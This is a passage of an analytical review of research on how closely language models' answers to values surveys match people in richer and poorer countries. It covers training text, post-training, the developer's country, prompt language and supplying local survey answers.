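Even the small gain for Egypt depends on how the answers are scored. The table leaves out cases where the paired Egyptian and American gave the same answer. With those cases included, Egypt's score was 50.9 before the extra training and 50.8 after it. When only exact matches counted, Egypt's score in the original comparison rose from 24.5 to 29.7, but the United States' score fell by more, from 36.7 to 27.7.

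The language of the prompt mattered too. With partial credit, Egypt's score rose from 44.7 to 49.5 when the questions were in Arabic, but fell from 48.0 to 46.2 when they were in English. Anything AceGPT-Chat learned about Egyptians from Arabic text apparently didn't carry over into English.

AceGPT-Chat also answered less consistently. AlKhamissi and colleagues asked each question in four wordings and scored how often a model gave the same answer, from 0 to 100. AceGPT-Chat scored 62 in English, compared with 79 for LLaMA-2-Chat. A model whose answers are partly random will imitate people from any country poorly, so its scores for two countries will tend to converge. Randomness may therefore account for some of the narrower gap.

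mT0-XXL is the same size as the LLaMA and AceGPT models and learned from a more balanced mix of languages, but it had the lowest score for Egypt of all four. A better mix of languages therefore doesn't guarantee a better match with Egyptians. The comparison is loose, though, since the models differ in much more than their training text.

#### Richer and poorer people in the same survey

The study also has some evidence from comparing people within countries, rather than rich countries with poor ones. Averaged over the models, languages and countries, the imitations were more accurate for people from higher social classes and for people with more education. These groups are also more likely to write online, which fits the explanation based on internet access and training text.

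The results for age don't fit the internet access explanation. Younger people are generally more likely to be online, but the models imitated older people more accurately. Only 25 of the 303 profiles were lower class, 7 had little education and 6 were under 20, so a few unusual people could affect the results.

### Adding text in six languages

Jian and colleagues ran a better-controlled version of the comparison between LLaMA-2 and AceGPT. They started with Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, and six versions that other developers had trained further on English mixed with Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish. They then gave all seven models the same tuning to follow instructions, so a difference in tuning can't explain the results.

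They tested how well each version imitated people in countries where its added language is the main one, 12 countries in all. Average accuracy improved for all six languages, but not in every country or on every question. For Arabic, the average gain was about 1.6 percent. Accuracy rose by 3.4 percent for Morocco and 0.9 percent for Egypt, and fell by about 1.2 percent for Jordan.

These gains are small compared with the differences between countries. In Jian and colleagues' main test, the chat version of Llama-2-7B had an average accuracy of 0.642 and a gap of 0.108 between its highest- and lowest-scoring countries. A gain of 1.6 percent on that average is about 0.01, or roughly a tenth of the gap.

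Differences among Arabic-speaking countries show why text in a country's language is a poor measure of text from that country. Jian and colleagues suggest that a shared collection of Arabic text may cover some countries and subjects better than others. If much of it came from a few countries, a model could learn a lot about their people and little about Jordanians.

The test could understate the effect of training text, because the extra text came after the main training, when the model had already learned from a huge amount of English. A model trained on a balanced mix from the start might behave quite differently.

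The comparison could also overstate the effect. The original model received no extra training before the tuning, so some of the gain may come from additional training in general rather than from the added language. Checking whether the Thai version also became better at imitating Turks would help separate the two.

Jian and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data is probably a central reason why models imitate some countries badly. All six averages rose, which supports their conclusion. But the gains were too small to give much reason to think that more text in local languages would close the gap by itself, at least when developers add it late.

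### Danish, Dutch and Portuguese

Another way to test whose views a model has learned is to prompt it in a particular language without naming a country. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) did this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese with six models: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and three sizes of Google's Gemma 2.

They asked each model to imagine a researcher interviewing ten representative citizens about a topic, such as abortion or confidence in the press, and to summarise the ten replies. Another model labelled each reply as for or against. For each of 35 topics, they compared the share in favour with the shares among real people in the United States and in the countries where the language being tested is spoken. They call a model US-centred in a language if its answers matched those of Americans better than those of the local population.

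| Prompt language | US-centred models, out of six |
|---|---|
| English | 6 |
| Dutch | 5 |
| Danish | 3 |
| Portuguese | 0 |

For English, the local population included people in Britain, Canada, Nigeria and other countries with many English speakers.

Danish and Dutch are useful test cases because each is spoken mainly in one country. Rystrøm and colleagues reasoned that if a model's values come from its training text, prompts in these languages should produce answers that reflect Danish and Dutch values, even though the languages make up only a small part of that text. If the values come from post-training, which is mostly in English, the answers should reflect American values. The Dutch results support the post-training explanation, and the Danish results are mixed.

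In the table, nearly every model matched the United States better than the Netherlands, but the United States had no advantage over Brazil or Portugal. This is almost the reverse of what we would expect if income alone explained the matches. The US advantage should then be clearest over Brazil and Portugal, because Brazil's income per head is only about a quarter of the US figure and Portugal is poorer than Denmark and the Netherlands, which are both rich.

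The amount of training text explains the results in the table somewhat better. Portuguese has far more speakers than Danish or Dutch, largely because of Brazil, so models have probably learned from more Portuguese text. But the models were US-centred more often in Dutch than in Danish, even though Dutch has several times as many speakers.

A model's performance in a language is another rough sign of how much of that language it has learned. In all four languages, Gemma models that did better on language tests also matched local values better. Among the OpenAI models, this pattern was clear only in English, and it reversed in Dutch. These trends are tentative because each family had only three models.

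The models' answers also correlated only weakly with any population's, at around 0.4 at most, whereas most of the countries in the study correlate with each other at 0.7 to 0.95. The models answered less consistently than repeated samples of real people did. Small differences between two weak correlations can therefore determine whether a model is closer to Americans or to the Dutch. On Tao and colleagues' value map, which used English prompts and different questions, GPT-4-turbo was closest to the Netherlands.

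The version that Rystrøm and colleagues published in September 2025 adds a third family of models, OLMo from the research institute AI2, and again finds no consistent link between language ability and matching local values. AI2 makes OLMo's training text public, so researchers could count how much of it comes from Danish, Dutch, Brazilian or Kenyan websites and compare that with how well the models match each country, holding income constant. That would test whether training text helps explain the link with income far more directly than figures on internet use can.

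## Do post-training and the developer's country change the pattern?

Post-training can move a model's default answers towards American ones, and extra preference training usually doesn't make a model better at imitating people around the world. The developer's country seems to matter little, since models from Chinese companies also tend to answer more like Americans than like Chinese people. The evidence comes from models released between 2023 and 2025, and the post-training studies cover only open models, most of them small.

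### How rewarding one reply over another changes answers

Post-training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains the model to imitate a set of good example replies. In preference training, a person or another model picks the better of two replies, and the developer trains the model to produce replies like the chosen one more often.

Annotators, who choose between a model's replies, are often told to favour helpful and harmless ones. But people in different countries may disagree about whether a reply that approves of divorce, or one that condemns it, is harmful. OpenAI reported that the annotators for InstructGPT, an early model tuned on such choices, were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) point out in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* that most human preference datasets since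 then lack this information.

Even a slight leaning among annotators could become a strong one in the model. Suppose a model approves of divorce in half its replies and disapproves in the other half, and annotators choose the approving reply 60 percent of the time. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method, in theory pushes the model towards these odds:

new odds = old odds × (share choosing the reply / share choosing the other)^(1/β)

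The setting β controls how close training keeps the model to its starting point. With β at 0.1, the new odds are 1 × (0.6 / 0.4)^10, or about 58 to 1, so the model would approve of divorce in 98 percent of its replies. Real training stops well short of this, and preference datasets probably contain few questions like those in value surveys. But preference training might still make a model worse at imitating a population, because it rewards the more popular reply, while people's answers are spread over several.

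### From base model to chat model

Ryan and colleagues compared nine open models at different stages of post-training, all built on Meta's Llama 2 or on Mistral-7B. They compared the models' answers to 245 international survey questions with those of people in the same seven countries, and measured similarity as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The table shows, in percentage points, how much closer Llama 2's answers were to those of Americans than to those of people in three other countries.

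| Compared with | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other models were also all closer to Nigeria than to the United States before post-training and closer to the United States afterwards. The US advantage over Germany, Australia and Brazil hardly changed.

Brazil is much poorer than the United States, so income alone would predict a growing gap there too. Cultural distance fits somewhat better, because Brazil's values are much closer to those of the United States than China's or Nigeria's are. Seven countries are too few to establish which is the better predictor, though.

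The change could also partly reflect how base models handle multiple-choice questions. A base model that barely follows the format may spread its probability fairly evenly over the options, which makes its answers about equally similar to those of every country. Post-training concentrates the probability on fewer options, which could make an existing leaning easier to see.

It is also unclear which stage of post-training matters more. Meta never released the version of Llama 2 between supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so outsiders cannot separate the two stages' effects on that model. In another test, Ryan and colleagues had models guess a secret word from a conversation between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English. Mistral-7B began at about 8 percent accuracy for all three. One version of supervised fine-tuning added 29 points for American English, 20 for Nigerian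 and 15 for Indian, and preference training then changed the scores much less. The test measured comprehension rather than values, but the results suggest that studies of preference training alone could miss an important source of bias.

#### A biased reward that didn't spread

Some preference training uses a reward model, a separate program that scores replies. Ryan and colleagues tested one called Starling, which was trained on GPT-4's preferences. They gave it 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, with each of 181 countries as a possible answer. On average, it ranked the United States above 99.4 percent of the other countries and below only Morocco. For the 21 countries in a 2017 Gallup poll, its ranking had a 0.93 correlation with Americans' ranking.

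The chat model tuned with these rewards rated countries much as the Mistral base model did, and its ratings had little in common with the reward model's. Ryan and colleagues suggest that rewards have little influence on a model's views of topics that don't come up in the training prompts. A model's ratings of countries aren't the same as its own survey answers, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a biased reward always produces an equally biased model.

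### Human labels against AI labels

Jian and colleagues ran preference training themselves, which makes its effect easier to isolate. They started with five models: Mistral-7B, two models based on Llama, and two sizes of Qwen2.5. They trained each on human preferences from HH-RLHF, a dataset of choices between replies, and separately on a version of the same data labelled by a GPT model.

They also used two training methods, DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several replies to each prompt (16 here), a reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This produced 20 new models, which they tested on imitating people in 59 countries.

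The table gives average accuracy for the three models with published starting scores. The figures in brackets show how much accuracy varied between countries, as a percentage of the average, so a lower figure means more even accuracy across countries.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.627 (3.6) | 0.538 (5.3) | 0.539 (4.5) |
| DPO, human labels | 0.579 (4.1) | 0.512 (6.8) | 0.514 (6.4) |
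| DPO, AI labels | 0.558 (3.7) | 0.502 (6.9) | 0.511 (6.5) |
| GRPO, human labels | 0.533 (5.2) | 0.511 (5.0) | 0.529 (4.8) |
| GRPO, AI labels | 0.533 (4.2) | 0.502 (5.3) | 0.520 (4.4) |

Accuracy fell in all 12 cases. The largest drop, 0.094 for Mistral-7B with GRPO, was nearly as large as the 0.101 gap between that model's best and worst countries before the extra training. Accuracy became slightly more even across countries in only two cases.

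Across all five models, human labels preserved accuracy better than AI labels in eight of ten comparisons, tied in one and did worse in one, but the average advantage was only about 0.005. The training method mattered far more for the Llama-based models. The Llama 2 version scored about 0.83 after DPO and about 0.61 after GRPO. Jian and colleagues don't tabulate its starting score, so it isn't clear how much of this difference is a gain from DPO and how much is a loss from GRPO.

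They repeated the test on the International Social Survey Programme, and again no combination of method and labels improved both accuracy and evenness overall.

These results don't show that preference training leaves the link with income unchanged. The evenness score measures how much accuracy varies, not whether it is lower for the poorer countries. All five models had already been through some tuning, so the experiment measures the effect of adding more. It also compares human annotators with an AI, rather than annotators in different countries, so it couldn't detect whether Kenyan and American annotators would reward different replies.

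The results are compatible with those of Ryan and colleagues, who measured default answers. Post-training could both pull a model's default answers towards American ones and make it worse at imitating almost everyone.

### Ten Chinese and ten American models

If models took on the values of their developers' country, Chinese models should answer more like Chinese people. The largest test of this, *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025), compared ten American and ten Chinese models, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

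The study used 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and the death penalty are justifiable, which over 5,000 Chinese and American people had answered. It also used a 36-item questionnaire on moral values such as loyalty, fairness and purity, answered by about 500 people from each country. Each model answered 20 times, in Chinese for comparison with Chinese people and in English for comparison with Americans. Similarity was in effect the correlation between a model's answers and one person's.

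On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to Americans was 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, on a scale from −1 to 1. This gap was only 0.03 larger for American models (about 0.315) than for Chinese ones (about 0.285). The comparison excludes five of the 20 models because they refused some of the questions. On the moral questionnaire, the developer's country made no detectable difference.

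The moral questionnaire result needs careful interpretation because Americans seem to be easier to match on it. Even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. But Haslett and colleagues found that all 20 models leaned towards Americans much more than those Chinese averages did. Americans aren't easier to match on the World Values Survey questions.

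An earlier study, which Haslett and colleagues discuss, reached the opposite conclusion. It found individualist values in GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini, and collectivist values in two Chinese models, ChatGLM-2 and Ernie. But its only human participants were 30 Chinese university students, so it couldn't show which country's population each model resembled.

The developer's country might matter more for political questions than for ethical ones. The Chinese government requires models to reflect socialist values, so a Chinese model could answer like an American about divorce and still follow the official line on government. Haslett and colleagues used only the survey's questions on ethics, so their results don't test this. The survey in China also left out some questions, including those on political regimes.

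### DeepSeek in English and Chinese

DeepSeek's models also lean towards the United States on Hofstede's survey. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025) gave the survey to two DeepSeek models and four OpenAI models, in English and in Chinese, and collected 20 completed surveys for each setting. It measured distance the same way as in Luther and Brown's comparison with six countries.

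In English, with no country named, DeepSeek-V3 was 68.5 points from the United States and DeepSeek-V3.1 was 76.25, almost the same as GPT-5 at 76.75. Both DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China in both English and Chinese, and remained so when the prompt gave them a Chinese identity. The exception in English was GPT-4, an American model, which was closer to China (127.75 points) than to the United States (191.75).

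The table gives the average distances for all six models when the prompt named no country.

| Prompt language | Distance from the US | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| English | 109 | 225 |
| Chinese | 145 | 191 |

Part of this lean probably comes from the scoring, because Luther and Brown again set the constants in Hofstede's formulas themselves. A respondent who scored 50 on everything would be about 50 points closer to the United States than to China. The models' average lean is 46 points in Chinese, no more than that respondent's, but 116 points in English, which is harder to attribute to the scoring.

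The evidence from Haslett and colleagues is therefore much stronger. *LLMs and Cultural Values* supports it, since the DeepSeek and Alibaba models it tested also matched the United States better than China.

Comparing only China and the United States can't show whether Chinese models lean towards a richer country or a culturally different one, since the United States is both.

### American, Polish and Chinese models on religion

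*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* tests how models answer when imitating particular types of people, rather than by default. It uses small models from three countries: Google's Gemma3-12B, Bielik-11B from a Polish open-source group, and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Each model played 63 types of person, such as a Chinese man over 65 with little education, and answered one question 100 times as each type: how important is God in your life? Slovakia stands in for Poland, which wasn't in Wave 7 of the survey.

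The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from real people's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | China | Slovakia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma (US) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

None of the models imitated its home population best, although Bielik's low figure for China may be an artefact of scoring. Qwen was worst at imitating Chinese people. On a scale from 1 to 10, 52 percent of the Chinese respondents chose 1, but Qwen mostly answered 7 or 8 when told to be Chinese.

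The researchers suspect that preference training discourages the dismissive answer about God that most Chinese people would give, because annotators rate a warm answer as safer. This is plausible, but they had no data on Qwen's annotators. Qwen is also by far the smallest of the three models, which could explain its poor imitation just as well.

The distance of 0.199 for Gemma and China is doubtful. The paper describes Gemma as answering 7 for nearly everyone, whatever their country. The Chinese average is 2.8, so the distance would have to be at least (7 − 2.8) / 9, or about 0.47.

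The same study shows that even brief tuning can reduce a model's errors for one country while increasing them for another. The researchers trained Bielik for 14 minutes on 1,180 answers typical of five groups of Americans, leaving out every question about religion. Its distance from those groups on the question about God fell by 17 percent, but its distance from Chinese people rose by 50 percent because it now gave more religious answers for them too. After similar training on Chinese answers, Qwen's average distance from the five Chinese groups it was meant to imitate rose by 14 percent.

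### Why the developer's country might matter so little

These studies make it unlikely that a model simply takes on the values of the country where its developer is based. They don't rule out that annotators or tuning data influence the model's values, because neither has to come from that country.

Developers in any country can train on much the same English-language web text, and often on the output of American models. Three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied in most detail were trained on preference data from GPT-4 instead of people. One of them, Zephyr, was also fine-tuned on a dataset that was 99.9 percent English. If Chinese companies use similar material, their models could acquire American leanings even if no annotators were American.

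The annotators' own values may also matter less than their instructions. Some of InstructGPT's annotators were from Southeast Asia, yet the default answers of GPT-3.5-turbo, a later OpenAI model, were closest to those of Swedes on the value map. OpenAI may have used different annotators by then, or the annotators may have applied the company's idea of a good reply rather than their own. Laboratories disclose too little about their annotators, instructions and tuning data for outsiders to tell which.

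## Does naming the country or using its language weaken the link with income?

Naming a country in the prompt can weaken the link between its income and how well a model matches it, but in the one direct test the link remained strong. Using the local language improves the match for some models and worsens it for others. Giving the model a few real survey answers from the country usually helps most, though one way of choosing those answers strengthened the link with income.

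These experiments can also help explain the link with income. A model may have learned roughly what Jordanians think but not use that information by default, in which case a better prompt should close the gap. If it never learned much about Jordanians, only new information should help.

If a prompt moves a model's answers close to a population's, the model had probably already learned something about those people. If the prompt fails, the model may lack that knowledge, or the prompt may just be a poor way to elicit it. Improvement after adding facts to the prompt is also ambiguous, because the facts could supply missing knowledge or help the model use something it had already learned.

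### Naming the country

Tao and colleagues told five OpenAI models to answer as an average person born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. The table shows the average distance on the value map between a model's answers and a country's.

| Model | No country named | Country named | Share of countries that got closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
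| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

Naming the country cut the average distance by 12 to 16 percent for the two oldest models and by 35 to 39 percent for the other three. The last column is a poor guide to the size of the improvement, because GPT-3 got closer to four in five countries but usually only slightly.

With GPT-4o, 31 of the 107 countries didn't get closer. The five that moved furthest away are all rich.

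| Country or territory | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 |
| Andorra | 0.21 | 2.26 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |

The first four were so close to the default answers that they had almost no room to improve. Taiwan started at about the average distance, so it had room to improve, but it still got worse. Jordan ended up only 0.36 away, so GPT-4o imitated Jordanians far better than it imitated the Swiss.

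That is the opposite of what the link with income would predict, though a few extreme cases don't establish a trend. Tao and colleagues didn't test income, but they published the distances for every country, so it would be easy to check whether GPT-4o's country-prompted answers still follow income.

The poor results for Finland and Switzerland may arise partly because the map compares a single set of answers with a national average. If 70 percent of a country's people say that most people can be trusted, a model that correctly picks the more common answer scores as if everyone had said so. Over ten questions, this could push the model's score well past the country's average.

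Qi and colleagues tested the link with income in GPT-3.5 Instruct. Naming the country in the prompt weakened income's coefficient by 0.21, to −0.56. If 0.21 is the difference between prompts that name the country and prompts that don't, the coefficient was about −0.77 without the name, so naming the country removed roughly a quarter of the link. The link with Western status also weakened, and both links remained significant.

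Naming the country helped only slightly, bringing the model about 0.26 standard deviations closer to that country's people on average. Based on the coefficient of −0.56, being about half a standard deviation richer would improve a country's match by the same amount.

GPT-3.5 Instruct is from the generation for which Tao and colleagues found country prompts least effective, so newer models might show a larger reduction.

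### Newer models and better questions

Wedgwood and colleagues tested four newer models on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, using 13 language-country pairs, including Arabic in Jordan, English in Kenya, Hindi in India and French in Canada. The table shows how much each prompt reduced the distance between a model's answers and people's answers, compared with asking in English without naming a country. That baseline distance was between 0.31 and 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. A negative figure means the distance grew.

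| Model | Local language only | User's country mentioned | Role-play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

GPT-5.4 had the same knowledge whichever prompt it received, but it improved more than twice as much when asked to predict a person's answer as when asked to play that person. A disappointing result from role-play is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge. Tao and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both used role-play, so their results may understate what their models knew. (Gemini's figures are a little less secure, because it gave usable answers to only 79 percent of the prediction prompts.)

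The improvements were largest for poorer countries. Under the prediction prompt, Jordan had the largest improvement for three of the four models, and the improvements were also large for Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia. The smallest improvements were for Britain, Canada and the United States, the three richest countries in the sample. For GPT-5.4, the improvements for these three were 0.010, 0.018 and 0.025, compared with 0.093 for India and an average of 0.114 for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. Qwen's answers even moved away from all three.

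Asking for a prediction therefore probably narrows the gap between rich and poor countries. But the improvement seems to depend on how different a country is from the model's defaults rather than on how poor it is. Russia is several times richer per head than India, yet GPT-5.4 improved almost as much for Russia (0.081) as for India. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models handle large, well-known contrasts better than fine distinctions between similar countries.

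The topic also mattered. GPT-5.4's distance fell by 0.187 on questions about religion and science, but the model did much worse on trust in institutions. It greatly overestimated Indians' trust and underestimated trust in China. The model may have less information about how people in these countries regard their institutions. A badly worded prompt is an unlikely explanation, since the same prompt worked well for religion.

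On average, the prediction prompt reduced the distance between GPT-5.4's answers and people's answers by only about a fifth. Some of the remaining distance would exist even if the model knew exactly how people had answered, because each model gave one answer per question while people's answers varied. If 60 percent of a population says yes and 40 percent says no, even the best single answer leaves a distance of 0.4.

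Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, avoided this problem by asking models to estimate the percentage choosing each option. They tested eight models on 144 questions from the same survey and scored closeness as one minus the rescaled Wasserstein distance. Their detailed results for China and Germany allow a small comparison between a poorer country and a richer one.

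Telling the model to answer as a member of the country's population narrowed Germany's lead over China in four models and widened it in the other four. The lead narrowed most for GPT-5, from 0.048 to 0.018, because China's score rose twice as much as Germany's. It grew from 0.032 to 0.049 for GPT-4. GPT-5 apparently had a good deal of information about Chinese opinion that it didn't use by default, while GPT-4 either had less or used less of it.

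### Changing the language

Jian and colleagues tested whether a local-language prompt improves imitation when the prompt already names the country. They used eight open models and 27 countries where the main language is Chinese, Arabic, Spanish or English.

One example is a survey question that asks people to choose between freedom and security. In the United States, 70 percent choose freedom, while in Jordan 90 percent choose security. When prompted in English to answer as Jordanians would, Qwen2.5-72B gave freedom a probability of 100 percent, but when prompted in Arabic, it gave security a probability of 79.2 percent.

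| | Freedom | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Americans | 70% | 30% |
| Jordanians | 10% | 90% |
| Model as Jordanians, in English | 100% | 0% |
| Model as Jordanians, in Arabic | 20.8% | 79.2% |

On the Jensen–Shannon measure with base-2 logarithms, the model's accuracy for Jordan on this question would rise from 0.24 in English to 0.98 in Arabic. The model received no new facts about Jordan, so missing knowledge alone can't explain the English answer. The model had learned to link something in the Arabic prompt with a preference for security.

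The model may favour security whenever someone asks in Arabic, whether the prompt names Jordan or another country. Asking it in Arabic to answer as an American would help settle this. If it still chose security, the language would be changing its answers without helping it distinguish one population from another.

Jian and colleagues chose this case to illustrate a large change, but the overall results are much more mixed. Local-language prompts usually improved accuracy, but the two Llama 3 models became less accurate for Arabic-speaking countries, and the smallest Qwen model became less accurate for Spanish-speaking ones. The improvements were fairly even across languages for four models, including Qwen2.5-72B. For the other four, they were concentrated in particular language groups, so accuracy became higher for a new set of countries than for the rest. With local-language prompts, the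 standard deviation of accuracy between countries was 2.3 percent of the average for Mistral-7B and 10.4 percent for Qwen2.5-3B.

Liu and colleagues report more consistent benefits from changing the language. Across eight languages and ten countries, it improved the match in over 82 percent of 240 combinations of model, country and prompt. The table gives average scores over their eight models.

| Prompt | China | Germany | Germany's lead |
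|---|---|---|---|
| English, no country named | 0.8124 | 0.8408 | 0.0284 |
| Local language, no country named | 0.8365 | 0.8608 | 0.0243 |
| English, country named | 0.8357 | 0.8607 | 0.0250 |
| Local language, country named | 0.8593 | 0.8771 | 0.0178 |

Prompting in the local language helped about as much as naming the country, and doing both helped more than either alone. But prompting in German helped nearly as much for Germany as prompting in Chinese did for China. A prompt that helps both countries almost equally can raise average accuracy without narrowing the gap between them much.

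Wedgwood and colleagues found almost no benefit from language alone, and Liu and colleagues mention an earlier study of Anthropic's Claude that found translating questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't help. The format of the answer may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues asked for the percentage of people choosing each option, which is close to asking for a prediction. A request for one answer in Chinese is less likely to make a model estimate what Chinese people in general think.

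Using a model built for the language isn't a reliable solution either. Wedgwood and colleagues also asked Jais-2-8B, a small Arabic model, to predict how Egyptians, Jordanians and Moroccans would answer. This moved its answers slightly further from those people's actual answers, by 0.022 on average, while all four larger general models moved closer, by 0.036 to 0.121.

### Using the language without naming a country

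Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, ran the broadest test of language alone. They put 13 questions to GPT-4o-mini about whether actions such as divorce, tax cheating and political violence are justifiable, asking each question ten times per language. For each country, they used the languages in which people there had taken the World Values Survey or its European counterpart, and weighted the answers by each language's share of the interviews. Kenya's score, for example, is 86 percent English and 14 percent Swahili.

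The model's answers changed with the language, but they still matched people in English-speaking and Western European countries best. Most of the well-matched countries have high incomes, but Vicario and colleagues didn't test income separately from culture, so this pattern isn't an estimate of income's effect.

Language also identifies a country only roughly. Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia are all compared with the same Arabic answers, so any difference in how well they match comes from differences in their people's views. Kenya's score is based mostly on the same English answers as Britain's. If Kenya matches worse, that mainly reflects how Kenyans' views differ from the model's English answers, and doesn't show how much the model knows about Kenya.

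How the answers changed depended on the topic. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the model's answers stayed near the range typical of WEIRD countries in every language. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this error. One passage describes the model as more restrictive than people elsewhere, but WEIRD populations are more accepting of these behaviours, so answers in their range should generally be more permissive. On tax cheating, bribery and similar offences, the model condemned almost everything in every language.

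The pattern was reversed for political violence. People in nearly every country reject it, but the model's answers varied widely between languages and were often near the middle of the scale. Real cultural differences are too small to explain this variation. Changing the prompt language can therefore change a model's answers without bringing them closer to local opinion. Similarly, most models in an earlier comparison still answered more like Americans than like the Dutch when prompted in Dutch.

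### Supplying local survey answers

Before each question, Jian and colleagues also told the model how the group it was imitating had really answered three other survey questions. For one group of young Ethiopians, they told it that 62.5 percent considered friends very important and that the whole group considered religion and work very important. They then asked how important family was.

They tried four ways of choosing the three questions. The first selected questions that shared words with the target, and the second selected questions that the model represented internally as similar to it. In the third, the model wrote a short expansion of the target question, and they searched for questions similar to the longer text. The fourth used concepts that often appear together in academic papers.

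The table gives the results for two models. Spread is how much accuracy varied between the 59 countries, as a share of the average.

| How the questions were chosen | GLM-4-9B accuracy | GLM-4-9B spread | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No survey answers | 0.739 | 0.0486 | 0.539 | 0.0446 |
| Shared words | 0.768 | 0.0255 | 0.608 | 0.0400 |
| Similarity | 0.754 | 0.0278 | 0.620 | 0.0373 |
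| Model's own expansion | 0.774 | 0.0259 | 0.573 | 0.0716 |
| Academic concepts | 0.753 | 0.0344 | 0.601 | 0.0429 |

Choosing questions by shared words cut GLM-4-9B's spread nearly in half. Several of the methods also flattened the slope relating its accuracy to GDP per head, because accuracy improved more for poorer countries than for richer ones. This is encouraging because Jian and colleagues had found an especially clear link with income for this model.

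Extra information can also widen the gap, as it did for Qwen2.5-7B. When the model expanded the question itself, its average accuracy rose, but its spread grew by more than half and its income slope became steeper. Jian and colleagues suggest that the expansion contained the model's own assumptions, which led the search to survey answers that fitted them. For example, on whether Mexicans trust people of another nationality, the model had put too much weight on "trust somewhat". Choosing questions by shared words moved its answers closer to Mexicans' actual answers, but the expansion method moved them back.

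A smaller spread in accuracy across countries doesn't guarantee a weaker link with income. ChatGLM3-6B's accuracy became more even across countries with every method, yet it followed the economic, political and other country measures more closely. This can happen when the extra facts remove mostly random differences between countries, so the smaller differences that remain correlate more strongly with wealth.

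Choosing questions by shared words also helped on the International Social Survey Programme, where it raised the nine models' average accuracy from 0.598 to 0.648 and lowered their average spread from about 0.040 to 0.024. The exception in the main test was Llama-2-7B, whose accuracy fell with every method, perhaps because it struggled with the longer prompt.

Liu and colleagues' results for China and Germany point the same way. In addition to naming the country, they gave models its real answers to five survey questions. In English, adding these answers raised China's average score from 0.8357 to 0.8601 but slightly lowered Germany's, from 0.8607 to 0.8576, so Germany's lead disappeared. We would expect this if models already had enough information about Germans but not about Chinese people. With local-language prompts, though, the answers raised both countries' scores, and Germany kept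 a lead of 0.0132.

### Why survey answers are such a strong aid

A group's answers to some survey questions can reveal much about its answers to related ones. If everyone in a group says that religion is very important in their lives, a model can infer that most of them will say the same about God, without knowing anything about Ethiopia. The improvement may therefore show that models can infer one survey answer from another, rather than that a few facts taught them about the country.

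The supplied answers also come from the same respondents the model has to match. Some of Jian and colleagues' groups are very small, and a figure of 62.5 percent could be 10 people out of 16. If those 16 happen to be unusually religious for young Ethiopians, the supplied answers will reveal that too, and the model can match the sample better without describing young Ethiopians in general any better.

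A useful check would be to name Ethiopia but give the model another country's survey answers. If the model followed those answers and ignored the name, most of the benefit would come from the answers. Giving the model Ethiopia's answers without naming the country would test the same thing.

Someone in Addis Ababa who asks a chatbot for advice won't have a table of how people of the same age and income answered three related questions. A company could look up these figures automatically, but only for countries where researchers have run the survey. Jian and colleagues' 59 countries include only four in sub-Saharan Africa: Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. Many everyday requests, such as how to divide an inheritance between siblings, may also have no closely related survey question.

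## Do models also describe poorer countries less favourably or less accurately?

Language models tend to rate richer places more favourably when researchers make them compare places, even on qualities such as beauty and morality, where wealth doesn't justify a higher rating. They also make larger errors about people in many poorer countries. Some of these errors are favourable, such as overestimates of how satisfied people in several African countries are with their lives. The studies that compare these results with economic conditions don't control for culture, and nearly all the models they tested came out before mid-2025.

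How a model rates a country is a separate question from whose values its answers resemble and how well it imitates people there. A rating can also be inaccurate without being unfavourable, as when a model overestimates how happy Ethiopians are.

### Rating the residents of 2,000 places

In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) asked five models to rate 2,000 populated places around the world from 0.0 to 9.9. Each prompt gave a place's coordinates, its address and the names of nearby places, followed by a topic such as "Average Morality of Residents". The instructions were to rate the place relative to all other populated places and reply with only a number.

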